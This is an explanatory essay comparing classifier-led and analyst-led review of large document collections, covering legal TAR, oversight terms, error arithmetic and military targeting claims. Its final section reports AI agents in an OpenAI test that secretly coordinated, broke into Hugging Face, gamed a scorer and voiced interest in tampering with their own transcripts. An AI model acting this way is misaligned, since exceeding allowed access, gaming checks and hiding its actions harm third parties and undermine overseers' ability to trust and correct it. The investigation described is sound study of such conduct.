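# Human Oversight of Machine Classifiers and Analyst-Led Work on Large Data Volumes

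## Two ways of getting through a large body of material

Human oversight of a machine classifier means that people supervise a program that sorts items, such as messages, documents, images or medical scans, into categories. The program gives each item a category, such as "relevant" or "not relevant", or a score for how likely it is to belong to one. Organisations use these programs when they have more material than their staff can read. In the older approach, analysts stay in charge of the search and get better tools for it. Law firms, hospitals, social media companies, police forces and intelligence agencies use one approach or the other, and often a mixture.

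In one American antitrust case cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), the defendants gathered the equivalent of eighty million pages. In a smaller case from 2020, handling 322,524 electronic documents cost about $791,700 from start to finish, and the lawyers' review took 3,620.9 hours.

### The analyst-led workflow

Suppose an investigator has a manufacturer's internal messages and wants to know whether anyone there knew about a faulty part before the company recalled it. To collect material, she picks the departments and months that look promising, searches for the part number, and asks former employees what staff called the part. As she reads, her question changes, because a message about a "supplier issue" may turn out to concern the same part, which gives her a new phrase to search for and new people to look at. She compares what she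 has found, checking who wrote what on which date, whether two accounts of a meeting agree, and what a test report showed the week before a manager called the part safe. Eventually she has enough to write a conclusion and set out the messages that support it.

Researchers call this kind of work sensemaking. *Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993) treats finding documents as one subtask of sensemaking, and warns that "speeding retrieval by itself may help very little" even when the task needs a lot of retrieval. UNH VisLab's *VTDP*, a university guide to designing displays for data analysts, says that major insights usually require detailed analysis first but rarely arrive during it.

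Search lets the investigator ignore most of the collection, and newer tools also find documents for her. *Semantic Interaction for Symmetrical Analysis and Automated Foraging of Documents*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes software that uses what an analyst does with the documents on her screen to fetch others from a much larger store. With ranking and summaries as well, she might cover a million messages and open only a few thousand. Software therefore determines much of what she sees, even when no classifier is involved. Analyst-led work differs from work with a classifier in who frames and reframes the question, and in who sees the material.

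### The classifier-led workflow

A classifier needs a question it can answer one item at a time, such as whether a given message discusses the faulty part. The question of whether the company knew the part was faulty is too broad to answer this way.

Lawyers have documented the rest of the procedure in detail, because litigation obliges each side to hand over relevant documents and the other side may dispute how it looked for them. They call the procedure technology-assisted review, or TAR. According to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), a team first decides which documents belong to the collection, and the software indexes their text. People who know the case then label a first batch as relevant or not relevant. They may find that batch by searching, interviewing the client or sampling at random, and they may also write an example of the kind of document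 they hope to find. The software uses the labels to identify which combinations of terms tend to occur in relevant documents, and it scores the unread documents. It may also select which documents people label next, such as those whose scores are least certain.

One common way to decide when to stop training the software is to compare its answers with a person's. The person labels a random sample of the collection, usually at the start, and the team checks the software's answers against those labels after each round of training. When more training no longer improves the match much, the team stops and picks a threshold. Documents that score at or above it count as relevant. People review those documents, someone tests a sample of the rest, and the party hands over the documents it is required to produce.

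In a later version, which vendors sell as TAR 2.0, training and review happen at the same time. Reviewers read the top-scoring documents, and the software uses their decisions to re-rank the collection. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, would stop when very few of the top-scoring documents left are relevant and those few are neither new nor important. (They favour this method and own the trademark on one form of it.) More recently, language models given written instructions have begun to replace the trained scorer. Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, present this as the same procedure with a new scorer.

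Other fields follow much the same sequence of labels, training, scores, threshold and review, and differ mostly in the final action. For example, a platform removes a post, a hospital calls a patient back, and a police force opens a file.

Many designs fall between the two workflows. *Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven ways to extract facts from trial records and online chats, ranging from reading by hand to full automation. With keyword search, or with software that proposes labels for the user to correct, a person still reads or scans the text and controls the result. In "human validation", algorithms make every prediction and a person checks each one, sometimes seeing only the relevant passage. In deferral, a person checks only some of the predictions, typically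 those with the lowest confidence. Closer to full automation, people label a few chosen examples at the start and the machine labels the rest. The line between analyst-led and classifier-led work falls somewhere around human validation, though a given system may combine the two.

### Where people enter a classifier-led workflow

Human judgement can enter a classifier-led workflow at five points. First, whoever labels the training examples, or writes the instructions for a language model, decides what "relevant" will mean for every later item. Second, someone must set the routing rule, usually mainly a threshold, which determines which items the classifier handles alone and which go to a person. Third, reviewers look at the flagged items, often seeing an extract (a score, a highlighted passage, a summary) rather than the whole item and its surroundings. Fourth, someone may check a sample of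 the unflagged items. Fifth, a person may decide what to do about a flag that a reviewer has confirmed, such as recommending a biopsy or passing a name to the police.

An organisation does not need a person in every one of these places. Grossman and Cormack distinguish two uses of the same software. In the usual one, lawyers read every document the software selects before handing anything over. In the other, the parties accept the software's labels for all documents outside the training set without anyone reading those documents first. They choose this in some merger inquiries, when money is short, or when the collection probably contains little confidential material. People still label the training examples and test the results.

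### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for this are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and people use "in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the term to any design in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. By that definition, a person at nearly any of the five places is "in the loop".

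*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a narrower test, which concerns the system while it is running. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. For example, if a system removes a post only after a moderator clicks "approve", the moderator is in the loop. If the system removes the post after ten minutes unless the moderator objects, the moderator is on the loop. The two screens might look almost identical, but when the moderator is away, the first system removes nothing, while the second removes every post it has selected for removal.

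This test establishes a person's causal position but does not measure the quality of their judgement, so a moderator who approves every item without reading it is still in the loop. Baum and Laux do not consider such a person an overseer, because their definition of oversight requires preparation for the job and a real ability to step in.

People on the loop can also act at different times. One may watch live and intervene before a decision takes effect. Another may read the logs every week and adjust the system, which helps only later decisions. A third may set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux call these approaches synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic, after-the-fact review will become more common as systems grow more autonomous, because it scales better.

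One workflow can contain several of these positions, so whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Suppose flagged messages wait for a reviewer's approval before the organisation acts, while unflagged ones pass straight through. The reviewer is in the loop for every action but has no part in handling the messages that pass. A colleague who samples the passed messages on Fridays is on the loop after the fact, and the manager who sets and resets the threshold is on the loop in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from hospitals, in which a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer reviews patterns in the errors, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

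### The basic measures, on an invented million messages

In this example, an organisation is searching a stream of 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of which are relevant. A classifier flags 95% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The figures are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
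| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are relevant, here 0.1%. *Recall*, known in medicine as sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the process finds, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant items that the classifier flags, here 19,980 of 999,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 950 of 20,930, or about 4.5%. A reviewer reading the flagged messages therefore sees roughly 21 irrelevant ones for each relevant one.

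People who meet this result for the first time often suspect a mistake. The reason for it is prevalence. The 95% applies to a thousand messages and the 2% to nearly a million, and 2% of nearly a million is a lot of messages. As a formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Before the classifier runs, the stream holds 1 relevant message for every 999 irrelevant ones. The classifier flags relevant messages at 47.5 times the rate of irrelevant ones (95 ÷ 2), so the flagged messages include about 1 relevant message for every 21 irrelevant ones.

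The same classifier is more precise when relevant messages are more common. If one message in ten were relevant, its precision would be about 84%. If only one in ten thousand were, precision would fall to about 0.5%. For half of the flagged messages to be relevant at the original prevalence, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 2% to just under 0.1%. The organisation can also change the threshold. Raising it generally increases precision and lowers recall, according to Relativity's *Review validation statistics*.

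The *elusion rate* is the share of messages the classifier did not flag that are relevant. Here it is 50 of 979,070, or about 0.005%. WilmerHale's *10 things new lawyers should know about technology assisted review* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a team samples the documents that the model marked as not relevant, counts the relevant ones, and uses the count to help estimate recall. Estimating recall matters when prevalence is low, because a program that flagged nothing would miss all 1,000 relevant messages and still have an elusion rate of only 0.1%.

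Recall also depends on where one measures it. The 95% is the classifier's recall alone. If reviewers then recognise nine in ten of the relevant messages in the flagged pile, the whole process finds 855 of the 1,000, and its recall is 85.5%. Grossman and Cormack call this end-to-end recall and insist on distinguishing it from the recall of any single stage. They also point out that nobody knows the true totals for a real collection. The team estimates them from human labels on the collection or a sample of it, and treats those labels as correct for that purpose.

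If every message takes one minute to read, one person would need about 16,667 hours to read them all, or eight years of forty-hour weeks. Reading only the flagged messages would take about 349 hours, or just under nine weeks. Labelling 3,000 examples for training and testing would add another 50 hours at the same pace. The one-minute figure is a guess that suits short messages. Butcher and colleagues report that a forensic psychologist needed over 600 hours to mark ten kinds of behaviour by hand in 24 online chats between child sex offenders and police officers posing as minors, or about 25 hours per chat.

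## Volume, speed and consistency

In the invented stream, the flagged messages take 349 hours to read and include 950 relevant ones. Someone reading messages at random for the same time could expect to find about 21. Finding 950 that way would require reading 950,000 messages, which is more than seven years' work for one person.

No competent investigator reads at random, so the comparison overstates the classifier's advantage. Searching for the part number would also do far better than chance. But a search returns only the messages that match it and leaves the rest unassessed, whereas the classifier scores all million against the same standard. It is also fast. In an interview for Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, Robert Keeling, a partner at the American law firm Redgrave, said generative AI reviews about two documents a second. At that pace the million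 messages would take about 139 hours, or just under six days running continuously, against 16,667 hours for a person. Keeling also acknowledged that the technology could not yet fully replace human review.

### The Maven figures

Some of the largest public claims about volume concern the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the software company Palantir supplies to the American military. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and people check the marks, compare the available weapons and order strikes. Most of the publicly available figures appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which took several of them from people with a stake in the subject.

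In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review what Maxar's satellites record in a single day. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Maxar benefits when customers worry about volume, but its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. At this scale, data usually goes unreviewed without a classifier. CSIS notes that some drone footage went entirely unreviewed during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

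The staffing figure comes from an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to the passage that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, made the same comparison in May 2025. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports his claim that the smaller team had outperformed the larger one. The comparison is between exercises and a war some twenty years earlier, and the quoted passage does not define "performance".

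CSIS itself makes the third claim, that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

These all measure output, so a cell that struck a thousand buildings in a day would score just as well if every one of them was the wrong target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate for the system or the analysts it helps.

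Classification also accounts for only part of the gain. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before these tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that people doing the same work used to move detections between eight or nine systems. Putting everything on one screen removes that labour even without a classifier, so an analyst-led team would benefit too.

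Whitworth also described an Army ambition for units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions equally, with one person making each, everyone would have 72 seconds per target.

### Head-to-head tests in document review

Lawyers have better evidence, because they can compare a method's answers with an expert's. In 2026 Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, which reports a test on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so discussing opioid sales was not enough.

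Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes a comparison of two workflows on the same documents. One used aiR for Review, a generative AI product from Relativity. In the other, 24 reviewers used Relativity's active-learning software, which learns from reviewers' decisions as they work. Cimplifi hosted the data and ran the human review, and the reviewers did not know they were in a study. A subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either workflow's answers and marked 73 as relevant.

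Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives the percentages and hours below. The counts are approximate and follow from the percentages.

| | Generative AI | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Relevant documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents flagged, of 1,000 | 220 | 120 |
| Hours of human work, whole collection | 18 | 1,123 |

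The difference in recall amounts to about 17 documents in the sample. In *Gen AI TAR*, an otherwise sceptical review of the study for a legal technology publication, Cameron accepts that the gap is too large to be noise.

The generative tool's high recall came with more false positives. It flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents in the sample, against about 8% for the team. That rate is tolerable in a collection where 7% of documents are relevant. In the invented stream, where only 0.1% of messages are relevant, it would send about 170,000 irrelevant messages to reviewers and take them about 2,800 hours, eight times the 349 hours assumed so far. Redgrave deliberately chose a hard test, and an easier question would probably produce fewer false flags. Still, high recall on a legal test does not guarantee a manageable workload when relevant material is rarer.

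Keeling stresses that the tool cut human hours by 98%, but that figure covers only the first pass. The tool would have flagged nearly 10,000 documents across the whole collection, and lawyers commonly read flagged documents before handing them over. The human team spent 1,123 hours on at most 45,004 documents, or at least a minute and a half per document. At that pace, reading the flagged documents would take about another 250 hours. The total would still be only about a quarter of the human team's hours.

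Both workflows in the study used a classifier, so it does not compare a machine with unaided people. Cameron adds that the team's 64% reflects one team and one set-up, a limitation also stated in the study. Relativity sells both products, published Keeling's article on its blog, and distributes the full report through its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it calls the study independent. Neither the article nor that page identifies who paid for the work.

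The expert later changed some of the answers used to judge the tool. After his blind review, he looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had flagged, this time with the tool's reasons and citations. He changed ten to relevant and, as Cameron reports, moved six more to "borderline". If those ten changes were right, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or about 12%, the same share that the tool missed when judged against his original answers. Nobody tested whether seeing the tool's reasons would also lead him to reject documents he had marked relevant. No second expert checked whether he had corrected mistakes or had simply found the tool persuasive.

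In a smaller study from the same firm, Keeling and three colleagues took 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal case and compared the human reviewers' decisions with those of aiR for Review. The published article's abstract reports recall of 83.9% and precision of 84.7%. These figures replace the 89% and 85% given in an advance excerpt from Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, which was marked as subject to change. The tool did less well at sorting documents by legal issue, where accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. To the extent that the earlier human decisions served as the answer key, the study measures how closely the tool reproduced them and cannot show that the tool did better than the reviewers.

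Relativity reports another comparison on its own website, between two cases it calls nearly identical. Later checks overturned 16.4% of the human reviewers' decisions in one case and 7.9% of the tool's decisions in the other, and the tool's review took 9 working days instead of 17. Relativity concludes that the tool was twice as accurate. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, because the two reviews covered different documents and an overturn rate also depends on how thoroughly the checkers looked. Similar claims are common in other fields. Meta says its systems make fewer mistakes than its human moderators, and studies of breast screening report less reading for radiologists.

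Reading every document by hand was already a questionable standard fifteen years ago. Grossman and Cormack (2011) used data from a 2009 research exercise in legal searching to compare software-assisted review with exhaustive manual review by the exercise's official assessors. The assisted review had higher recall and precision, and people had to inspect only a small fraction of the collection. Manual review is a poor standard partly because reviewers differ. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, research since then has consistently found that human reviewers disagree on borderline documents.

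### Three meanings of consistency

Relativity attributes its tool's result partly to "greater consistency", since the tool "provides a single perspective across the entire document set". People use "consistency" to mean at least three things: repeatability (a judge gives the same answer each time it sees the same item), agreement (different judges give the same answer on an item), and sometimes correctness. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, because a judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

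Unless someone retrains it or changes its threshold, an ordinary trained classifier scores and classifies a given message the same way every time, regardless of the day or how many messages it has already processed. Human reviewers cannot guarantee that consistency.

When an organisation replaces 24 reviewers with one classifier, the disagreements disappear from the record, but the borderline documents that caused them are still borderline. The organisation also loses an easy way to find those documents, which is to check where two reviewers disagree. Another classifier might well have given different answers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about the same individuals. The "single perspective" is then one of several that the organisation could have chosen, all with the same accuracy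 on paper.

Language models given written instructions are less repeatable than trained classifiers in one respect, because their answers depend on how the instructions are worded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment that reworded a prompt in several ways while keeping its meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points from the original. Swapping in synonyms made a difference of only about 3 points, which could have been chance. Sentence structure therefore mattered more than vocabulary in this experiment, so a lawyer or policy officer who edits the instructions only for style may still change the results.

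*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports substantial disagreement across prompts with the same meaning in both models it tested. The variation exceeded roughly 20%, the level at which researchers usually start to worry about disagreement between human annotators. The paper also treats stability and accuracy as separate measurements. This distinction matters because an organisation can get steadier answers by freezing its prompt without showing that the wording was right.

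In the invented stream, even slight instability would add many hours of reading. If someone reworded the instructions and the new version flagged 1% of the irrelevant messages that the old one passed, the pile would grow by about 9,800 messages, or nearly half, and take another 163 hours to read.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested each model with 64 versions of its instructions on the same texts. The answers generally varied more on texts where human annotators had also disagreed, although the strength and even the direction of this link differed between models. Running several prompts could therefore recover some of what an organisation loses when it stops using several readers.

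Changing the model raises the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the model version along with the prompt to make the work easier to reproduce. Organisations that rent a model may lose the version they tested when the supplier retires it. The replacement is in effect a new classifier, and they will not know how it differs from the old one until they run both on the same items.

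### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

Suppose staff at the manufacturer called the faulty part "the clip", and 50 relevant messages use only that name. A classifier whose training examples never included the nickname will probably miss all 50, whichever department or month they come from, and running it again will give the same result.

Suppose ten reviewers read the same 50 messages, five each, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of working out what "the clip" means, independently of the others. If the classifier's training examples also have a 30% chance of including the phrase, both methods find 15 messages on average. But the classifier has a 70% chance of missing all 50, while the chance that all ten reviewers fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A reviewer who works out the meaning can also tell the other nine. An investigator who needs to know whether the company knew about the fault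 would much rather have a few of these messages than a 30% chance of getting them all.

A majority vote also reduces errors when several reviewers judge the same item and their errors are independent. If three such reviewers each miss 10% of relevant messages, their majority vote misses only 2.8%. Three copies of the same classifier make the same errors, so if one misses 10%, a vote among them does too.

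Repeated errors have one advantage: people can fix them in bulk. Once someone notices "the clip", the team can add examples or change the instructions and rerun the whole stream in under a week. They can't do this for the errors of ten reviewers who each had a few bad afternoons. But someone has to notice the repeated error first, and in the Redgrave study the standard check missed errors. The human team sampled the documents it had set aside and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The expert randomly sampled the whole collection and put the figure at 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, the software trained on that decision, and the usual check could not detect the mistake. One person's mistake could therefore affect how the software ranked similar documents for everyone.

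An obvious safeguard is to ask a second model. Its value depends on whether it fails on the same items as the first. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when one judge's errors say nothing about the other's and 1 when the two always err together. A group of *n* judges with average correlation ρ is worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

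*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of about 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, with a range of about 1.2 to 1.6 across the model families listed. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone.

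Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests this may be because the companies train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to tune their models to human feedback, and build on the same basic architecture. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced. Forecasting also differs from sorting messages, where the answer is often in the text, so the exact figures may not carry over to document review.

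High correlation alone does not prove that the models share a defect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that expected agreement depends on how hard the items are. Two judges who both get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong will look correlated even if neither has influenced the other. Human reviewers can look correlated for the same reason. Reviewers on one team also share a written protocol, and all of them may miss whatever it leaves out. In *Beyond the Bar*, Reff, Traylor and colleagues gave a language-model prototype the kind of protocol a human team would receive, and an omission there could mislead both. The ten reviewers in the example were assumed to be independent. If their supervisor had told them all to look only for the part number, they would have missed "the clip" about as consistently as the classifier did.

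## What analysts do that a classifier does not

An analyst changes what she looks for based on what she reads. Ten reviewers who look only for a part number are doing a classifier's job by hand, because someone else has already decided what they should look for.

### Two linked loops

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who studied intelligence analysts, describe this kind of work as two linked loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst looks for material, filters it, reads it and pulls out useful passages. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges the passages, builds an explanation and revises it until it fits the evidence. Each step adds structure to the material and takes more effort than the last. The steps might look like this in the recall investigation.

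| Product of the step | The investigator's version | When a classifier leads |
|---|---|---|
| "Shoebox" of possibly useful material | Messages from her searches | The classifier selects it |
| Evidence file | Passages she copies out | Software may highlight passages; a reviewer confirms them |
| Schema, or way of arranging the evidence | A timeline of tests, meetings and assurances | A person builds it |
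| Hypothesis | "The manager knew by March" | A person forms it |
| Presentation | Her written conclusion | A person writes it, perhaps from a machine's draft |

A classifier therefore does much of the work in the foraging loop but little in the sensemaking loop. The work does not divide cleanly between the two, because analysts move back and forth. An investigator who finds a gap in the timeline, for example, goes back to search for messages from that week. But a classifier needs its category before it starts, when nobody has yet built the timeline that would reveal the gap.

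Pirolli and Card had earlier worked on this problem with Russell and Stefik, two colleagues at Xerox. Their paper, *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell et al., 1993), defines sensemaking as searching for a representation (a way to organise the data) and putting the data into it to answer particular questions. Analysts use the items that don't fit, called "residue" in the paper, to work out a better representation.

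### Revising the question

Suppose the investigator opens a message in which a manager writes, "Let's keep this one off the tracker until after launch." She has been asking who knew about the fault. Now she also wants to know who kept it out of the company's records, so she starts reading about the tracker.

A classifier trained to find messages about the part will keep finding those messages until the team changes it. Labelling another 3,000 examples would take 50 hours at the pace assumed earlier. With a language model, someone can rewrite the instructions in minutes and rerun the whole stream in six days. Asking a new question now takes much less time, but somebody still has to think of it, and the reviewers see only the 20,930 messages that the classifier picked for the old question. The manager's message doesn't mention the part. If it scored below the threshold, no reviewer will read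 it, and the question about the tracker may never come up.

Continuous review, the TAR 2.0 method, avoids some of this. If reviewers find one tracker message and start marking others like it as relevant, the software moves similar messages up the list. But the labels they gave last week still reflect the old question unless someone changes them.

### Linking messages that are harmless alone

On 3 March an engineer sends a manager a file with the note "Test 14, see page 6." On 5 March the manager books a room for them both. On 9 March he tells a customer, "No open issues on our side." Together these messages suggest that the manager had seen a bad test result before he reassured the customer, though none of them would stand out on its own. An investigator would want to read page 6 to check.

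A classifier that scores one message at a time will probably give all three a low score. Scoring combinations instead is impractical, because a million messages make about 500 billion pairs, and this example requires comparing three at a time. The investigator avoids that problem by choosing what to compare. She already suspects the manager, so she puts his messages in date order.

Software can make such links when someone knows in advance what ties the items together. Meta (2026), in an announcement about its moderation systems, describes a test in which AI prevented an account takeover. Someone had logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta says these changes look harmless in isolation to a person reviewing the account, while the AI identified them as a threat. The changes were linked because they all happened on one account. An organisation could do something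 similar with messages by scoring whole conversations, or everything one person wrote in a week. Links are lost largely because of what is chosen as the item to score, and a better choice can recover some of them. A link between two people who never wrote to each other would be harder to recover.

### Weighing the source and the context

Analysts consider who made a statement and what motives that person may have had. "The part is fine" is stronger evidence from the engineer who tested the part than from a salesman who heard it secondhand, but a classifier that reads only the text would score the two messages the same. Adding each sender's job to the data would help. The team would have more trouble adding the fact that the engineer's bonus depended on the launch date, which gave the engineer a reason to say the part was fine.

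Repetition causes a related problem. If forty messages all repeat one email in which the quality manager called the part safe, the investigator has one source. The classifier may correctly flag all forty, since each discusses the part. Anyone who then counts the flagged messages for and against the part will count one person's opinion forty times.

American intelligence standards already require analysts to describe their sources and methods in detail, including limitations and potential biases, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. The article proposes extending the standards to AI, so that analysts would also record what data went into the tool, what prompts people gave it and why they chose that model. These records would help a reader judge the tool, but not the engineer's honesty.

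### Noticing a kind of case nobody defined

A warehouse worker writes that his supervisor told him to put new date labels on old stock. The message has nothing to do with the faulty part, so a classifier would be correct to mark it "not relevant". An investigator who read it would probably stop to consider it, because it may be evidence of a separate fraud.

In Russell and colleagues' account, this message is residue, and it should make someone reconsider the categories. A classifier with only two categories leaves no residue, because it puts every message in one or the other. Low confidence scores are an imperfect way to find such messages, because a classifier can give a high confidence score to a message unlike anything in its training examples. The organisation could use a separate tool to pick out unusual messages. If that tool marked the strangest 0.5% of the stream, someone would have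 5,000 messages to read, which would take about 83 hours, and most would probably be jokes, automatic notices and messages in the wrong language.

Analysts miss cases too. An investigator who opens 5,000 of the million messages leaves 995,000 unread, probably including the warehouse worker's. The investigator can recognise an unexpected case when she sees it, but she may never open that message. A classifier run on all the messages might have flagged it if someone had thought to set it up to detect such cases.

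### What to delegate, and what to record

*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so officers recruit people who can, then interpret their reports. The division between senses and sense-making roughly matches the two loops. When an agency uses a classifier, it passes on part of a job that decision-makers had already delegated to it.

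In another article for The Cipher Brief, a group of practitioners who build intelligence programmes propose that a model take in raw data, sort it into areas of interest that analysts have defined, and update mathematical predictions. Analysts would set the scope of the questions, examine the quality and biases of sources, and decide how much weight the model gives to different events. In principle, this keeps people in charge of revising the question and weighing the source. The proposal addresses less fully how anyone would notice a case that fits none of the defined areas, because the model sorts the data into areas that already exist. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also from *Studies in Intelligence*, goes further and proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time, each adapting to the others. That could help analysts get from a new question to a new search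 sooner.

The practitioners also dispute the idea that AI makes analysis shallower. They argue that a finished intelligence report already leaves out most of the analyst's reasoning, including the rival explanations she considered and her doubts about sources. With AI tools, she could record each judgement as structured data when she makes it, and the agency could score it, unrevised, once the outcome was known.

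One scoring method they mention is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no forecast is

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An analyst who gives an 80% chance that the company will announce a second recall scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the average shows whether her probabilities deserve trust, and the stored reasoning may show which assumption went wrong.

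This is an advantage over a report that says a recall is "likely" and never gets checked. The practitioners overstate the advantage when they call accuracy measurable "for the first time in history", since Philip Tetlock's forecasting projects, which they cite, scored forecasts without these tools. They accept that recording judgements won't in itself make analysts more accurate. Scoring also requires a known outcome. Analysts can check whether a second recall happens, but nobody may ever establish what the manager knew on 9 March. Structured data also limits what an analyst can record. If she must enter a source's reliability as a number, some of what she knows won't fit, which is a smaller version of the problem with the warehouse message.

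AI can help with the sensemaking loop more directly. According to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, AI tools can now test rival hypotheses at scale, which analysts have long had to do by hand. In the recall investigation, a tool could search for every message that contradicts "the manager knew by March". The investigator would still lead the work and might do it better.

### Reading for motive: the OpenAI agents' messages

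In a 2026 investigation, people had to delegate even the reading that analysts usually do themselves. In July, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they did it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an ordinary reading speed,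 a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens.

The researchers therefore used other AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort messages, look for patterns and pick out passages for people to read. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Sorting messages into categories gave useful counts. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. But that figure doesn't explain why the agents attacked. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, but within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers anyway. They wrongly believed that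 the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so stolen ones would have been of little use to them.

To reach this conclusion, the researchers had to connect messages from the board's first day with an attack that came days later. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and compared the messages with those agents' reasoning. Their conclusion matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the answers would not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in. The researchers could read the agents' written reasoning, an advantage the recall investigator lacks, since managers don't usually attach their private reasoning to an email. Even that written reasoning may not fully explain why the agents acted.

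Some of the counts depended heavily on definitions. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other tampering with the scorer. The meaning of a word could also depend on context. The researchers first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a group project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, which a count of the messages containing the word would not have shown.

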